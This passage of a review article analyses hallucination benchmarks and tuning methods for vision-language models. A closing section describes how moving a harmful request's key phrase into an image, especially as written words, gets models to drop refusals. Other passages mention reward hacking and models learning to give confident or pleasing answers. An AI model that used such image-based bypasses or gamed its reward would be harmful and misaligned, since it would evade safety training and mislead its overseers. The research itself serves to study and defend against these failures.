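This formula leaves out correct "no" answers, so F1 can hide a bias toward "yes". Suppose a test asks about 50 present and 50 absent objects, and a model answers "yes" for all 50 present objects and 45 of the absent ones. It gets 50 "yes" answers and 5 "no" answers right, so its accuracy is 55%, but its F1 is 100/145, or 69%. The table compares it with two other invented models.

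| Answers | Accuracy | F1 | Yes rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes" for all 50 present and 45 of the absent objects | 55% | 69% | 95% |
| Right for 35 of the present and 35 of the absent objects | 70% | 70% | 50% |
| "Yes" to every question | 50% | 67% | 100% |

The model that nearly always answers "yes" has an F1 score almost as high as the model that gets 70% of the questions right, but their yes rates differ.

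The models of early 2023 showed exactly this habit. These are the results that Li and colleagues reported:

| Model | Accuracy, random | Accuracy, adversarial | F1, adversarial | Yes rate, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | 54.4% | 50.8% | 67.0% | 99.1% |
| mPLUG-Owl | 53.3% | 50.7% | 66.8% | 98.7% |
| MultiModal-GPT | 50.0% | 50.0% | 66.7% | 100.0% |
| MiniGPT-4 | 77.8% | 66.6% | 71.4% | 66.7% |
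| InstructBLIP | 88.7% | 74.4% | 78.5% | 69.0% |

LLaVA's F1 of 66.98 on the adversarial set, which also appears in Bai and colleagues' larger table, is nearly what a program would score by always answering "yes". All five models did worse on the adversarial set than on the random one, as expected if frequent object pairs cause hallucinations. However, accuracy could hardly fall further for the three models that nearly always answered "yes".

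Yes bias also weakens the evidence that POPE is a stable measure. Li and colleagues tried four wordings of the question on LLaVA and got F1 scores between 66.67 and 68.65, while CHAIR per object ranged from 10.5% to 18.8% across wordings of the caption request. But a model that always answers "yes" scores 66.67 under any wording, so LLaVA, which scored close to that, was a poor choice for testing whether wording affects POPE.

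The researchers also checked whether answers matched captions for the two models that had a better balance of "yes" and "no" answers. InstructBLIP answered "no" for 1,303 objects and mentioned none of them in its captions. MiniGPT-4 answered "no" for 1,445 and mentioned five. Both models' "no" answers were therefore largely consistent with their captions. The check did not cover LLaVA, whose captions left out many of the objects it confirmed when asked. Its yes rate of nearly 100% measures how it answers direct questions, and is much weaker evidence of how often it invents objects unprompted.

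### Adding examples whose answer is "no"

If one-sided examples caused the habit, then balanced examples should reduce it without preference training. Liu, Lin and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Mitigating Hallucination in Large Multi-Modal Models via Robust Instruction Tuning* with LRV-Instruction, a dataset of 400,000 examples that GPT-4 wrote from detailed captions and object coordinates, again without access to the images. Besides ordinary instructions, it wrote misleading ones that mention an absent object, give a real object the wrong attribute, or alter a fact such as a name or a date. The example answers correct these mistakes.

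Ten expert annotators checked 500 examples and found 85% of the answers acceptable. Any improvement would therefore have to come despite many faulty answers in the data, which helps to separate two of the suspected causes.

Liu and colleagues fine-tuned mPLUG-Owl again on its usual data mixture, but replaced the LLaVA examples with LRV-Instruction. The table shows the results on POPE.

| Set | Accuracy, original | Accuracy, with LRV-Instruction | F1, original | F1, with LRV-Instruction |
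|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 52% | 86% | 68% | 88% |
| Popular | 57% | 73% | 66% | 79% |
| Adversarial | 60% | 65% | 64% | 73% |

The gain is large on the random set and small on the adversarial one, but the original model's figures look doubtful. All three sets ask about the same objects that are present in the images, so recall should hardly change between them. The reported accuracy and F1 imply a recall of nearly 100% on the random set and about 71% on the adversarial one, whereas Li and colleagues measured about 99% on both. If their figure is right, the original model's accuracy on the adversarial set was nearer 50%, and the gain was larger than the table shows. However, Li and colleagues' human-labelled results are not directly comparable, because Liu and colleagues' scores for LLaVA, MiniGPT-4 and InstructBLIP closely match those from a version of POPE with automatic object labels.

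The model still answered yes too often. Its accuracy of 65% and F1 of 73% imply that it answered yes to about 80% of the questions when half the objects were present. Balanced examples taught it to reject absent objects much more reliably when they were unlikely in the scene, such as a giraffe in a kitchen, than when they were plausible, such as a microwave.

On MME, a benchmark of yes-or-no questions that people wrote, the retuned models improved both on questions whose answer is "no" and on those whose answer is "yes", so they were not simply saying "no" more often, which would have made them worse on objects that are present. mPLUG-Owl rose from 55% to 78% on the "no" questions and from 62% to 69% on the "yes" questions. MiniGPT-4 rose from 54% to 68% and from 53% to 58%, respectively, even though only its connector was trained.

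LRV-Instruction also differs from the LLaVA examples in covering 16 tasks and keeping answers under 30 words, so these comparisons alone do not show that the misleading instructions were responsible. Liu and colleagues tested this more directly by varying the share of misleading instructions within their own data. As that share grew, accuracy on misleading instructions rose, but accuracy on ordinary ones fell. Accuracy on ordinary instructions was 95% with two ordinary instructions for each misleading one, 92% with equal numbers, 87% with two misleading instructions for each ordinary one, and 10% with misleading instructions only. Supervised tuning can thus produce a habit of answering "no" as readily as a habit of answering "yes", depending on the examples.

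The training helped with more than absent objects. GPT-4 scored answers to misleading instructions from 0 to 10, and the average rose from 4.20 to 8.90 for absent objects, from 2.46 to 6.50 for wrong attributes, and from 2.57 to 6.25 for altered facts. GPT-4 had also written the training examples, and the test examples came from the same process, so these scores probably favour the retuned model. But three human experts also ranked its answers above those of the five other models. Guo and colleagues list LRV-Instruction among methods that need no training, but using it requires tuning a model. They also describe a similar dataset, CIT, in which ChatGPT wrote equal numbers of "yes" and "no" questions and people checked them.

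More supervised tuning on other data can instead lower POPE accuracy. *Logit Lens Supervision for Patch-Level Explanations in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that this happened when a model had ordinary tuning on RefCOCO, a dataset of phrases that pick out objects in images. With an added loss that ties words to the matching image patches, tuning on the same data raised accuracy above its starting point. The result therefore depends on the loss as well as the choice of examples. The added loss did not use human preferences either.

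### Errors in the test itself

POPE treats MSCOCO's labels as the truth, but some are wrong. *Interpreting and Mitigating Hallucination in MLLMs through Multi-agent Debate* (2024) mentions a plate labeled "bowl" and tables that even people could not confidently call dining tables. In *RePOPE*, Neuhaus and Hein (2025) measured the problem. Two people looked at all 500 images again and agreed on a new label for every question.

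| Original answer | Label confirmed | Label wrong | Ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes" | 76.9% | 9.3% | 13.8% |
| "No" | 94.0% | 1.7% | 4.3% |

The errors are mostly wrong "yes" labels, so they favor models that tend to answer "yes". If annotators labelled a scooter "motorcycle", a model that correctly says there is no motorcycle is marked wrong, while a model that always answers "yes" is marked right. Neuhaus and Hein corrected the wrong labels, removed the ambiguous questions and scored 17 models on both versions. InternVL2.5-26B fell from first place to tenth by average F1, while the larger InternVL2.5-78B rose from twelfth to second. On the original questions, the smaller model had answered "yes" 54.0% of the time and the larger one 43.7%.

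Small differences on the original POPE therefore mean little. The extreme results of 2023 are more reliable, because label errors of this size cannot explain a yes rate of 99%. None of the 17 newer models came near that rate. After the correction, "yes" is the right answer to about 43% of the questions, and the models' average yes rates ranged from 39.5% to 54.9%.

The 17 models include InternVL2.5-8B and InternVL2.5-26B both with and without MPO, a preference-training method that Yu and colleagues describe as aimed mainly at reasoning. MPO did not reduce yes bias in either model. On the original adversarial set, the 8-billion-parameter model answered "yes" for 23.1% of the absent objects without MPO and 24.7% with it, and the 26-billion-parameter model did so for 24.1% and 33.7%. With corrected labels, average F1 was also lower with MPO, by 0.5 points for the smaller model and 3.1 for the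 larger. The comparison covers only two pairs, and the preference data was about reasoning rather than hallucination.

### Scores of newer models

POPE, CHAIR and a broader benchmark called AMBER are still standard. *Beyond Attention Imbalance* (2026), for example, uses a version of POPE with 27,000 questions from three image collections. But POPE no longer separates good models well. Neuhaus and Hein report that many models get more than 90% right on both present and absent objects, and they recommend adding tests with harder absent objects. *Seeing without Looking* (2026) investigates whether benchmarks such as POPE test vision, partly by letting models answer "unknown".

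AMBER asks about attributes and relations as well as the existence of objects. *Dual-Pathway Circuits of Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports how an intervention inside several models changed their hallucination rates, both in percentage points and relative to the starting rate. Dividing one figure by the other gives the approximate rates before the intervention:

| Model | POPE, adversarial | AMBER, existence | AMBER, relations |
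|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-v1.6-7B | 5% | 20% | 38% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 8% | 22% | 46% |
| InternVL3-8B | 16% | 23% | 41% |
| Llama-3.2-Vision-11B | 18% | 26% | 14% |

The correct answer to every AMBER question in this test is "no", while POPE mixes "yes" and "no" answers, so the choice of questions may explain some of the gap between the columns. Even so, Qwen3-VL-8B wrongly accepted nearly half of the false relations, a poor result for a model that makes few mistakes on POPE. Each figure is based on only 400 questions.

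HallusionBench has 1,129 questions about 346 figures and tests, among other things, whether a model relies on the image or on what it already knows. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) gives these scores, where higher is better:

| Model | With extended reasoning | With little or none |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 67.4 | 63.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B | 66.0 | 61.5 |
| Gemini Flash | 63.5 | 59.1 |
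| GPT-5 mini | 63.2 | 55.9 |

Bai and colleagues list a score of 65.28 for GPT-4V, a 2023 model. That score is plain accuracy over all questions, while the newer scores may combine several measures, so comparing them cannot show whether models have improved.

Extended reasoning helped all four models on HallusionBench, but it does not help on every kind of question. *ReactBench* (2026) reports hallucination rates for individual questions. In one set of twelve, step-by-step reasoning lowered Qwen3.5-9B's rate from 50.3% to 25.5% on one question and raised it from 2.0% to 20.2% on another. Without step-by-step reasoning, the larger Qwen3.5-27B's rate ranged from 1.1% to 57.0% across the same twelve questions.

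## LLaVA with and without preference training

In September 2023, Sun and colleagues presented LLaVA-RLHF, which they describe as the first multimodal model trained with RLHF. The experiment is old for this field, but it comes close to a direct test because it compares three versions of one model: the original LLaVA, a version with better supervised data, and that second version after RLHF.

The researchers trained the second version, LLaVA-SFT+, on 98,000 of LLaVA's synthetic conversations and about 122,000 human-annotated examples from older datasets: 83,000 yes-or-no questions from VQA-v2, 16,000 multiple-choice questions from A-OKVQA and 23,000 captions from Flickr30k. To make LLaVA-RLHF, they then ran reinforcement learning on 72,000 questions, using a reward model trained on their 10,000 human comparisons. They built every version in two sizes, with 7 billion and 13 billion parameters.

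### MMHal-Bench

Sun and colleagues also wrote a new test, MMHal-Bench, because they had found that a model's answers to yes-or-no questions sometimes disagreed with its detailed descriptions. The test has 96 image–question pairs, 12 for each of eight question types: attributes, absent objects, comparisons, counting, spatial relations, surroundings, descriptions of the whole image, and a mixed group that includes reading text. When asked whether the jam on a slice of bread was strawberry, LLaVA answered yes, although the photograph shows toast with no jam.

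GPT-4 acts as the judge. The version available at the time could not take images, so it received a list of the kinds of object in the picture, a human-written answer and the model's answer. It then chose a rating from 0 to 6:

| Rating | Hallucination | Information in the answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Yes | Not informative |
| 1 | Yes | Somewhat informative |
| 2 | Yes | Very informative |
| 3 | No | Not informative |
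| 4 | No | Somewhat informative |
| 5 | No | Very informative |
| 6 | No | Very informative, with good analysis |

The hallucination rate is the share of answers rated 0, 1 or 2. For two models, GPT-4 agreed with human judges 94% of the time on whether an answer contained a hallucination. An evasive answer can still score 3, so Sun and colleagues recommend also using a test of helpfulness.

### One or two answers out of 96

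The last column here converts each published rate into a number of answers.

| Model | Average rating | Hallucination rate | Hallucinated answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA, 7B | 1.55 | 0.76 | 73 |
| LLaVA-SFT+, 7B | 1.76 | 0.67 | 64 |
| LLaVA-RLHF, 7B | 2.05 | 0.68 | 65 |
| LLaVA, 13B | 1.11 | 0.84 | 81 |
| LLaVA-SFT+, 13B | 2.43 | 0.55 | 53 |
| LLaVA-RLHF, 13B | 2.53 | 0.57 | 55 |

Models trained on better supervised data gave 9 fewer hallucinated answers at 7B and 28 fewer at 13B. After RLHF, the 7B model gave one more hallucinated answer and the 13B model gave two more.

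With 96 questions, chance can produce sizeable differences. If the questions were a random sample, the standard error of a rate of 0.67 would be √(0.67 · 0.33 / 96), or about 0.048. The difference between two such rates, treated as independent, has a 95% margin of about 13 percentage points, or 13 answers. The 7B result is therefore compatible with RLHF lowering the rate by about 12 points, raising it by about 14, or having no effect. Since all the models answered the same questions, a question-by-question comparison could narrow this range, but it can't be made from the published rates.

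By the same calculation, the improvement of 9 answers at 7B could also be chance. The improvement of 28 at 13B is too large to be chance, but the choice of questions exaggerates it. Sun and colleagues picked questions on which the original 13B LLaVA hallucinated, so almost any other model would look better.

The 7B model's average rating rose from 1.76 to 2.05 after RLHF, even though the number of hallucinated answers did not fall. The rating also depends on how informative an answer is, so a hallucinated answer can move from 0 to 2 without becoming true. The abstract's claim of a 60% improvement on MMHal-Bench must also refer to the rating, since no version of LLaVA cut its hallucination rate by more than about 35%.

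### Learning to guess

Sun and colleagues attribute hallucination partly to false statements in synthetic training data and partly to supervised tuning itself. The people who write example answers look at the image without knowing how much of it the model's encoder captures, so their examples can reward guessing at details the encoder missed, because an admission of uncertainty would not match the example. One MMHal-Bench photograph shows a book called "Proverbial Philosophy". When asked for its name, LLaVA answered "The Over-Soul".

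Preference training could correct this habit, because raters can prefer an admission of not knowing to a wrong guess. When Sun and colleagues asked about the rider of the parked motorcycle, LLaVA-SFT+ answered that he was a man, while LLaVA-RLHF answered that the image did not give enough information. But the hallucination rate did not fall after RLHF, as it should have if such corrections were common.

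The reward model is one possible reason. It started as a copy of the tuned 13B model, modified to output a single score, so it probably had many of the same blind spots. A model in training can exploit them by finding answers that score well without being better, which researchers call reward hacking. To make this harder, Sun and colleagues also gave the reward model five human captions of the image for ordinary questions, and three human explanations of the right answer for A-OKVQA questions. If an answer mentions a dog and none of the captions does, the reward model can give it a lower score. But captions leave out most small objects, so they can't reveal every hallucinated object.

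Two fixed rules supplemented the reward model. One lowered the reward for long answers to general questions and to requests for descriptions, because longer answers tended to contain more hallucinations. The other added 2 points for a correct answer to a yes-or-no or multiple-choice question and nothing for a wrong or irrelevant one. Sun and colleagues call the whole method Factually Augmented RLHF.

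### Rewards for confident error

Preference training can also encourage guessing. Alansari and Luqman (2025), in *Large Language Models Hallucination*, a survey of text models, warn that RLHF may favour coherence and confidence over factual accuracy. A model can learn to give definite answers when it lacks the knowledge, or to say what evaluators will approve of. The survey bases this on other researchers' work and does not measure how often it happens.

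The scoring rule for fixed-choice questions shows how it could. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, "I can't tell" earns 0 and a wrong answer loses c points. A model that is right with probability p gains from guessing, on average, when

p > c / (1 + c).

If c is 3, guessing is worthwhile only when the model is right more than 75% of the time, while if c is 0, any chance of being right is enough. Sun and colleagues' rule corresponds to c = 0, provided that "I can't tell" counts as irrelevant (awarding 2 points instead of 1 makes no difference). The rule applied to about 22,000 of the 72,000 questions. The reward model's score may have offset this incentive, so we can't conclude from the rule alone that LLaVA-RLHF guessed more.

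An example that Sun and colleagues chose to illustrate helpfulness also fits the warning. The photograph shows a sign welcoming people to Houston, and the human answer is that it was taken at an airport there. LLaVA-RLHF named George Bush Intercontinental Airport and placed the scene in the baggage claim area. The human answer supports neither detail, and Houston has two large airports.

But the same problem can arise in supervised tuning, where example answers may require knowledge the model lacks. Alansari and Luqman also list risks from supervised tuning, including overfitting to narrow data.

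### More data or another stage

Sun and colleagues also varied the data and the training method separately with 7B models. LLaVA-Bench, in the last column, uses GPT-4 to compare a model's answers with those text-only GPT-4 gives from descriptions of the images.

| Training | MMHal-Bench rating | LLaVA-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised, original LLaVA data | 1.3 | 81.0 |
| Supervised, with VQA-v2 added | 2.0 | 30.4 |
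| Supervised, with all three datasets added | 1.8 | 86.3 |
| Original data, then ordinary RLHF | 1.4 | 85.4 |
| All three datasets, then ordinary RLHF | 1.8 | 93.4 |
| All three datasets, then Factually Augmented RLHF | 2.1 | 94.1 |

GPT-4 scored the answers higher after ordinary RLHF, but the model's MMHal-Bench rating barely changed. Sun and colleagues attribute this to longer answers that earned higher rewards without being more accurate. Supervised tuning with VQA-v2 alone brought the rating to 2.0, nearly as high as the best RLHF version, but the model became much worse at conversation, perhaps because it had learned to answer in a word or two. These ratings are imprecise, since the original LLaVA scores 1.3 in this comparison and 1.55 in the detailed results.

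On POPE, the added supervised data raised F1 from 76.0% to 82.7% and lowered the yes rate from 77% to 47%. After RLHF, F1 fell to 81.5% and the yes rate fell to 42%. The supervised examples therefore corrected most of the model's bias toward answering yes.

Another experiment gives some support to the method, rather than the data, as the explanation. Sun and colleagues used their reward model to discard 30%, 50% or 70% of LLaVA's original examples, then tuned LLaVA on the rest. MMHal-Bench and POPE scores hardly changed. One explanation they propose is that removing suspect examples still left LLaVA without any signal against its own mistakes. The other is that the reward model was too weak to pick out the bad examples.

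### Correcting the answer instead of ranking it

Yu, Yao and colleagues (2024) reported a stronger result for preference training in *RLHF-V*. They argue that rankings give an unclear signal, because annotators struggle to choose between a description that gets the time on a clock wrong and one that invents some flags, and because a ranking doesn't show the model which words were wrong. Their annotators instead rewrote the false parts of about 1,400 answers from the model Muffin. The answers averaged 64 words, with between two and three corrections each. Each original and its corrected version formed a preference pair that differed mainly where the model had made a mistake.

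Their loss is a version of DPO that gives each token in a corrected passage five times the weight of other tokens. It also divides by the weighted length so that longer answers gain no advantage from length alone.

Human judges then marked hallucinations in answers to 146 questions, made up of the 96 from MMHal-Bench and 50 requests for descriptions. The full method also included supervised tuning on VQAv2, and a separate test of that tuning helps to divide the credit:

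| Version | Wrong objects | Wrong numbers | Any hallucination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muffin | 33.6% | 26.0% | 74.7% |
| Muffin with VQAv2 tuning only | 34.3% | 17.1% | 65.1% |
| RLHF-V, with the preference stage | 21.9% | 14.4% | 55.5% |

The abstract reports a 34.8% reduction in the hallucination rate. This is the relative fall in answers with wrong objects, which dropped from 33.6% to 21.9% of the 146 answers, a difference of 17. Answers with hallucinations of any kind fell by 28, with 14 attributable to VQAv2 tuning and 14 to the preference stage. The supervised VQAv2 examples helped most with numbers and did nothing for objects, so the whole improvement on objects came from the preference stage. That improvement is about 12 percentage points, slightly more than its margin of error of about 10.

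The corrections themselves seem to have mattered more than the extra weight on corrected words. With ordinary DPO, 57.5% of answers contained a hallucination, only three more answers than with the weighted loss. Just 200 corrections reduced hallucinations about as much as 2,200 rankings from Sun and colleagues' data. But when Yu, Yao and colleagues applied their method to LLaVA, the hallucination rate fell by only 5.9% in relative terms, or about 7 of 146 answers.

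They also had people re-examine MMHal-Bench answers, because they found that GPT-4 could not reliably detect hallucinations from the benchmark's incomplete descriptions. The human judges found hallucinations in 65.6% of LLaVA-RLHF's answers, whereas GPT-4 found them in 57%. RLHF-V hallucinated in 52.1%, the same as LLaVA-1.5, which had only supervised tuning. Because RLHF-V is built on Muffin, a different model from LLaVA-1.5, this does not mean that the preference stage had no effect, but it does mean that better supervised training produced an equally good result on these questions.

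### Apple's comparison of preference data

In *Understanding Alignment in Multimodal LLMs* (2024), Amirloo, Fauconnier and colleagues at Apple tried to remove some of these differences by starting every run from LLaVA-1.6-7B and cutting three published preference datasets to 5,000 examples each. They also replaced the MMHal-Bench judge, a text-only GPT-4, with GPT-4o, which was given the image, because GPT-4 had marked correct details as hallucinations when the human answer did not mention them.

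The table gives the results with DPO. Helpfulness is a score for open-ended answers, and the last column gives the share of labelled objects the model mentioned in its descriptions.

| Preference data | MMHal-Bench rating | Helpfulness | Objects mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.75 | 80.9 | 68.1% |
| VLFeedback (ranked answers) | 3.00 | 83.1 | 68.0% |
| POVID (GPT-4V adds errors to good answers) | 2.93 | 81.9 | 71.8% |
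| RLHF-V (human corrections) | 3.35 | 72.1 | 64.7% |
| BDHS (the model generates the errors) | 2.99 | 85.0 | 74.1% |

The model trained on the human corrections from RLHF-V got the highest rating, but its answers were the least helpful and mentioned the fewest objects. Some of its advantage may therefore come from saying less. Most of the other differences are small for a test of this size. If individual ratings typically lie about 2 points from the average, the margin of error for one model's average is about 0.4.

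The row for BDHS, a method Amirloo and colleagues developed, is the most useful for separating the effect of the training method from that of the data. BDHS takes good answers from LLaVA's existing supervised data and creates a bad version of each by hiding most of the image from the model while it rewrites parts of the text. The model then learns to prefer the original. This requires no new human judgments and no stronger model, yet LLaVA's POPE score rose from 86.4% to 88.8%, and the model became more helpful and mentioned more objects. The result suggests that a model can learn something from comparing good and bad answers that it did not learn from copying the good ones. But Amirloo and colleagues did not run further supervised tuning on the same examples, so part of the gain could come from additional training.

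Two runs tested whether learning from a stronger model explained the gains. In one, all the preferred answers came from GPT-4V. In the other, they came from LLaVA-1.5-7B, which is generally weaker than the model being trained. GPT-4 supplied the errors in both runs. The ratings were nearly identical, at 3.02 and 3.01.

With the same images and questions, PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning method, performed about the same as DPO, with a rating of 3.09 compared with 3.07. When the reward model came from POVID, reinforcement learning made the model's answers collapse.

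A reward model built on LLaVA-1.5 and trained on POVID picked the preferred answer 99% of the time on POVID but only 24% of the time on RLHF-V, well below chance. When trained on RLHF-V and tested on POVID, it did so 12% of the time. Amirloo and colleagues suspect that the reward models had learned to recognise unedited answers, which are the preferred ones in POVID but the rejected ones in RLHF-V. A reward model can therefore score almost perfectly on familiar data without having learned to compare an answer with the image.

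### Newer models and controlled comparisons

*RL makes MLLMs see better than SFT* (Song, Yun and colleagues, 2025) included the supervised comparison that Apple's study lacked. The researchers built models from Qwen2.5 language models and SigLIP2 image encoders and first gave them ordinary supervised tuning. They then used 20,000 examples, each with a preferred and a rejected answer, to train one copy of a model with further supervised tuning on the preferred answers and another with DPO on both.

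DPO did better than supervised tuning, especially on questions that depend on visual detail. With one of the encoders, its lead was 4.2 points on charts and text in images and 2.4 points on other vision-heavy questions. On questions that depend more on knowledge, the lead was only about 0.3 points. In a test with different amounts of data, DPO on 3,000 examples averaged 60.4%, compared with 59.5% for supervised tuning on 40,000.

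The image encoder also improved. When Song and colleagues tested it separately from the language model on ImageNet, a standard image-classification task, the encoder trained with DPO was 1.8 points more accurate in one comparison. This could matter for hallucinations that start with a missed detail, but the experiments measured correct answers rather than hallucination rates. The gain also requires developers to update the encoder, and Qwen's developers kept theirs unchanged during both supervised tuning and DPO, according to the *Qwen2.5-VL Technical Report* (2025).

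*Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (2026) measured hallucination after preference training and included a control for the preference labels. The researchers trained a 2-billion-parameter model with DPO on three sets of paired answers it had generated. A verifier chose the better answer in the first set, a reward model chose it in the second, and the choice was random in the third. The share of object mentions that were hallucinated fell from 8.3% to 7.3%, 7.9% and 8.2%, respectively. The researchers conclude that the labels added little. The verified pairs produced ten times the reduction of the random ones, but there were also more of them (3,462 against 1,999), so the effect may not come from the labels alone.

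Preference training also has drawbacks on newer models. *DA-DPO* (2026) tests a form of DPO that adjusts for the difficulty of each preference pair. On Qwen2.5-VL-3B, it lowered AMBER's hallucination rate from 48.8% to 42.3%. But the share of objects the model's descriptions covered fell from 68.0% to 57.6%, and its POPE score fell from 88.6% to 80.6%. The Qwen2.5-VL models had already been through a DPO stage before release, so this experiment measures only the effect of additional preference training.

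Supervised tuning can also improve recent models. *Hallucination at a Glance* (2025) reports that tuning on images with small, controlled edits raised LLaVA-1.6-7B's POPE score by 1.8 points, from 95.6% to 97.4%. Amirloo and colleagues gained 2.4 points on the same model with BDHS, but from a starting score of 86.4%. The two studies must therefore have scored POPE differently, so their similar gains do not show that the methods work equally well.

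## Refusal of harmful requests when an image is added

A language model that has learned to refuse harmful requests can stop refusing some of them after visual instruction tuning, which Ye and colleagues attribute to the lack of safety examples in the tuning data. They also consider the image encoder a weakness because developers often leave it unchanged during tuning, so it never learns to resist harmful or manipulated pictures. Attackers also have more ways to manipulate an image than text, since they can alter thousands of pixels slightly but can change text only by swapping whole tokens.

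To tell these two problems apart, researchers need to make the same request with and without an image. A model that has lost its refusals should also comply more often with harmful requests in plain text, while a weak encoder matters only when there is an image.

### The test of Janus-Pro

Ye and colleagues included an image with every request when they tested DeepSeek's Janus-Pro-7B, a model that both interprets and generates images, so their test cannot show whether adding an image changes how often the model refuses harmful requests.

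One of the two benchmarks they used, SIUO, has 167 pairs of text and image that are harmless separately but can lead to an unsafe answer together. Janus-Pro gave unsafe answers to 84.4% of the open-ended questions, compared with 78.4% for LLaVA-1.5-7B and 46.7% for GPT-4V. Janus-Pro gave only ten more unsafe answers than LLaVA, a difference that could be due to chance. Its rate fell to 73.1% when the questions were multiple-choice. Refusals learned from text offer little protection on this benchmark, because the text alone gives no reason to refuse.

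The other benchmark was MM-SafetyBench, where the request is harmful from the start. Liu, Zhu and colleagues had GPT-4 write questions for 13 scenarios and discarded those it answered precisely, which left 1,680. They then moved each question's key phrase, usually the part that makes it harmful, from the text into an image. The reworded text refers to the image, so a model has to combine the two to work out what the user wants. Each question has three image versions (a generated picture of the subject, the key phrase as written words, and both together), for a total of 5,040 question-image pairs.

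Even without an image, LLaVA-1.5's attack success rate was about 80% or more in the five scenarios covering politics and legal, financial or health advice. The table therefore gives averages over the other eight scenarios, weighted equally.

| Form of the request | LLaVA-1.5-7B | LLaVA-1.5-13B | Janus-Pro-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | 11.4% | 15.6% | Not tested |
| Generated picture | 16.1% | 16.1% | 21.5% |
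| Written key phrase | 55.2% | 56.1% | 70.0% |
| Both | 55.6% | 57.0% | 67.7% |

Janus-Pro was less safe than LLaVA in all three image versions. In the illegal-activity scenario, its attack success rate was 36.1% with a generated picture and 97.9% with the written phrase. Ye and colleagues' averages across all 13 scenarios are harder to compare because they are plain means for LLaVA but not for Janus-Pro. With generated pictures, the published averages are 46.1% for Janus-Pro and 45.4% for LLaVA-1.5-7B, but Janus-Pro's plain mean is 44.4%, slightly better than LLaVA's. Ye and colleagues suggest that Janus-Pro's combined design, its language model or a lack of safety training could explain the results, but the test cannot show which.

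For LLaVA, most of the increase came from the written phrase. A generated picture alone made little difference, perhaps because a model that can't identify the subject can't give a harmful answer about it. Unrelated pictures didn't seem to matter either. When Liu, Zhu and colleagues paired harmful questions with random images in a preliminary trial, LLaVA-1.5's attack success rate was 5.1% for illegal activity and 2.3% for hate speech, about the same as for text alone. They suggest that a relevant image activates the connection between vision and language, which developers trained without safety examples. When the image is irrelevant, they suggest, the language model still determines the response.

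### Refusals with and without an image

The most direct recent measurements come from *MMALIGNER* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, August 2026). It tested six models on 972 requests from eight harmful categories of MM-SafetyBench, each in a text-only and an image version. That count matches the total for the eight scenarios in the table above. GPT-4o mini judged whether each answer was a refusal.

| Model | Refusals, text only | Refusals, with image | Fall in points | Share of refusals lost |
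|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 41.56% | 0.62% | 40.94 | 99% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 30.35% | 4.01% | 26.34 | 87% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 82.00% | 49.79% | 32.21 | 39% |
| Llama-3.2-Vision-11B | 76.23% | 49.28% | 26.95 | 35% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 83.02% | 57.00% | 26.02 | 31% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 69.03% | 46.91% | 22.12 | 32% |

The paper reports that refusals fell by an average of "31.61%" across the four open models. This figure is in percentage points. The average refusal rate dropped from 57.5% to 25.9%, a relative decline of about 55%. LLaVA-NeXT and Llama-3.2-Vision lost almost the same number of points, but LLaVA-NeXT started with a much lower refusal rate, so it lost a larger share of its refusals.

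The size of the fall in refusals is uncertain because a later experiment in the same paper gives different rates. Zhang, Li and colleagues set aside 200 of the 972 pairs for training and tested the unmodified models on the other 772. LLaVA refused 25.4% of these image requests, which is incompatible with the first result of only about six refusals in all 972. LLaVA-NeXT refused 29.2%, almost as many as in the text-only test. Qwen2.5-VL refused a smaller share than before (36.5%) and Llama-3.2-Vision a larger one (61.3%). Zhang, Li and colleagues don't explain the discrepancy, which could come from a different choice of image version or a change in how the judge worked. If the text-only rates stayed the same, the average fall would be about 19 percentage points instead of 32, and LLaVA-NeXT's refusal rate would hardly fall.

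### From a missing refusal to a harmful answer

A model that doesn't refuse may still give a harmless answer, for example because it misread the image. Putting part of a request into an image makes misunderstandings more likely, so a lower refusal rate could simply mean that the model didn't understand the request.

The judge was instructed to count warnings, redirections and bare descriptions of the image as refusals, which removed some of these cases. In the first of two checks, Zhang, Li and colleagues asked GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3 Flash whether the two versions of each request had the same intent. For harmful requests, the models judged the intent to be the same in 97% and 98% of cases. But according to the published instructions, the models were given only the text part of the image version. If so, they could not have verified that the image supplied the missing phrase.

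In the second check, GPT-5.4-mini compared answers that were not refusals with the original text request. On average, 61% fully addressed the request, 31% partly addressed it and 7% were off topic. LLaVA's answers were off topic most often, at 16%, and only 25% of LLaVA-NeXT's answers fully addressed the request. The paper describes the check as covering every answer that was not a refusal, but the percentages appear to come from samples of about a hundred or fewer answers per model.

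The models usually engaged with the request, but a response that does so is not necessarily harmful. In the experiment with 772 requests, a separate classifier, Llama Guard Vision, judged whether the answers were harmful. The following shares combine its results with the refusal rates, assuming that it judged no refusal harmful.

| Model | Refused | Judged harmful | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 25.4% | 38.6% | 36.0% |
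| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 29.2% | 27.7% | 43.1% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 36.5% | 14.0% | 49.5% |
| Llama-3.2-Vision-11B | 61.3% | 10.0% | 28.8% |

Qwen2.5-VL failed to refuse 63% of the requests, but Llama Guard classified only 14% of its answers as harmful. This is hard to reconcile with the second check, in which GPT-5.4-mini rated about 70% of the model's non-refusals, or about 44% of all its answers, as fully addressing the request. Either Llama Guard missed many harmful answers or GPT-5.4-mini applied a loose standard for what counts as addressing a request. The true rate of harm probably lies between 14% and 44%.

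### Forgotten or not triggered

There are two main explanations for the missing refusals. Ye and colleagues favour the first, which is that visual tuning damages what the language model had learned, so developers need to teach it again. The second is that the model can still refuse, but a harmful request that arrives through an image doesn't trigger a refusal.

*How Does Vision-Language Adaptation Impact the Safety of Vision Language Models?* (2024) supports the first explanation. It reports that safety declines during visual tuning even when the training data is safe, and its analysis of the weights suggests that the tuning may affect layers involved in safety. Supervised safety tuning and RLHF reduced some of the risk but didn't fully prevent the decline, and the models refused too many harmless requests. The paper proposes merging the weights of models trained separately for vision and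 for safety, because the two kinds of training have conflicting objectives.

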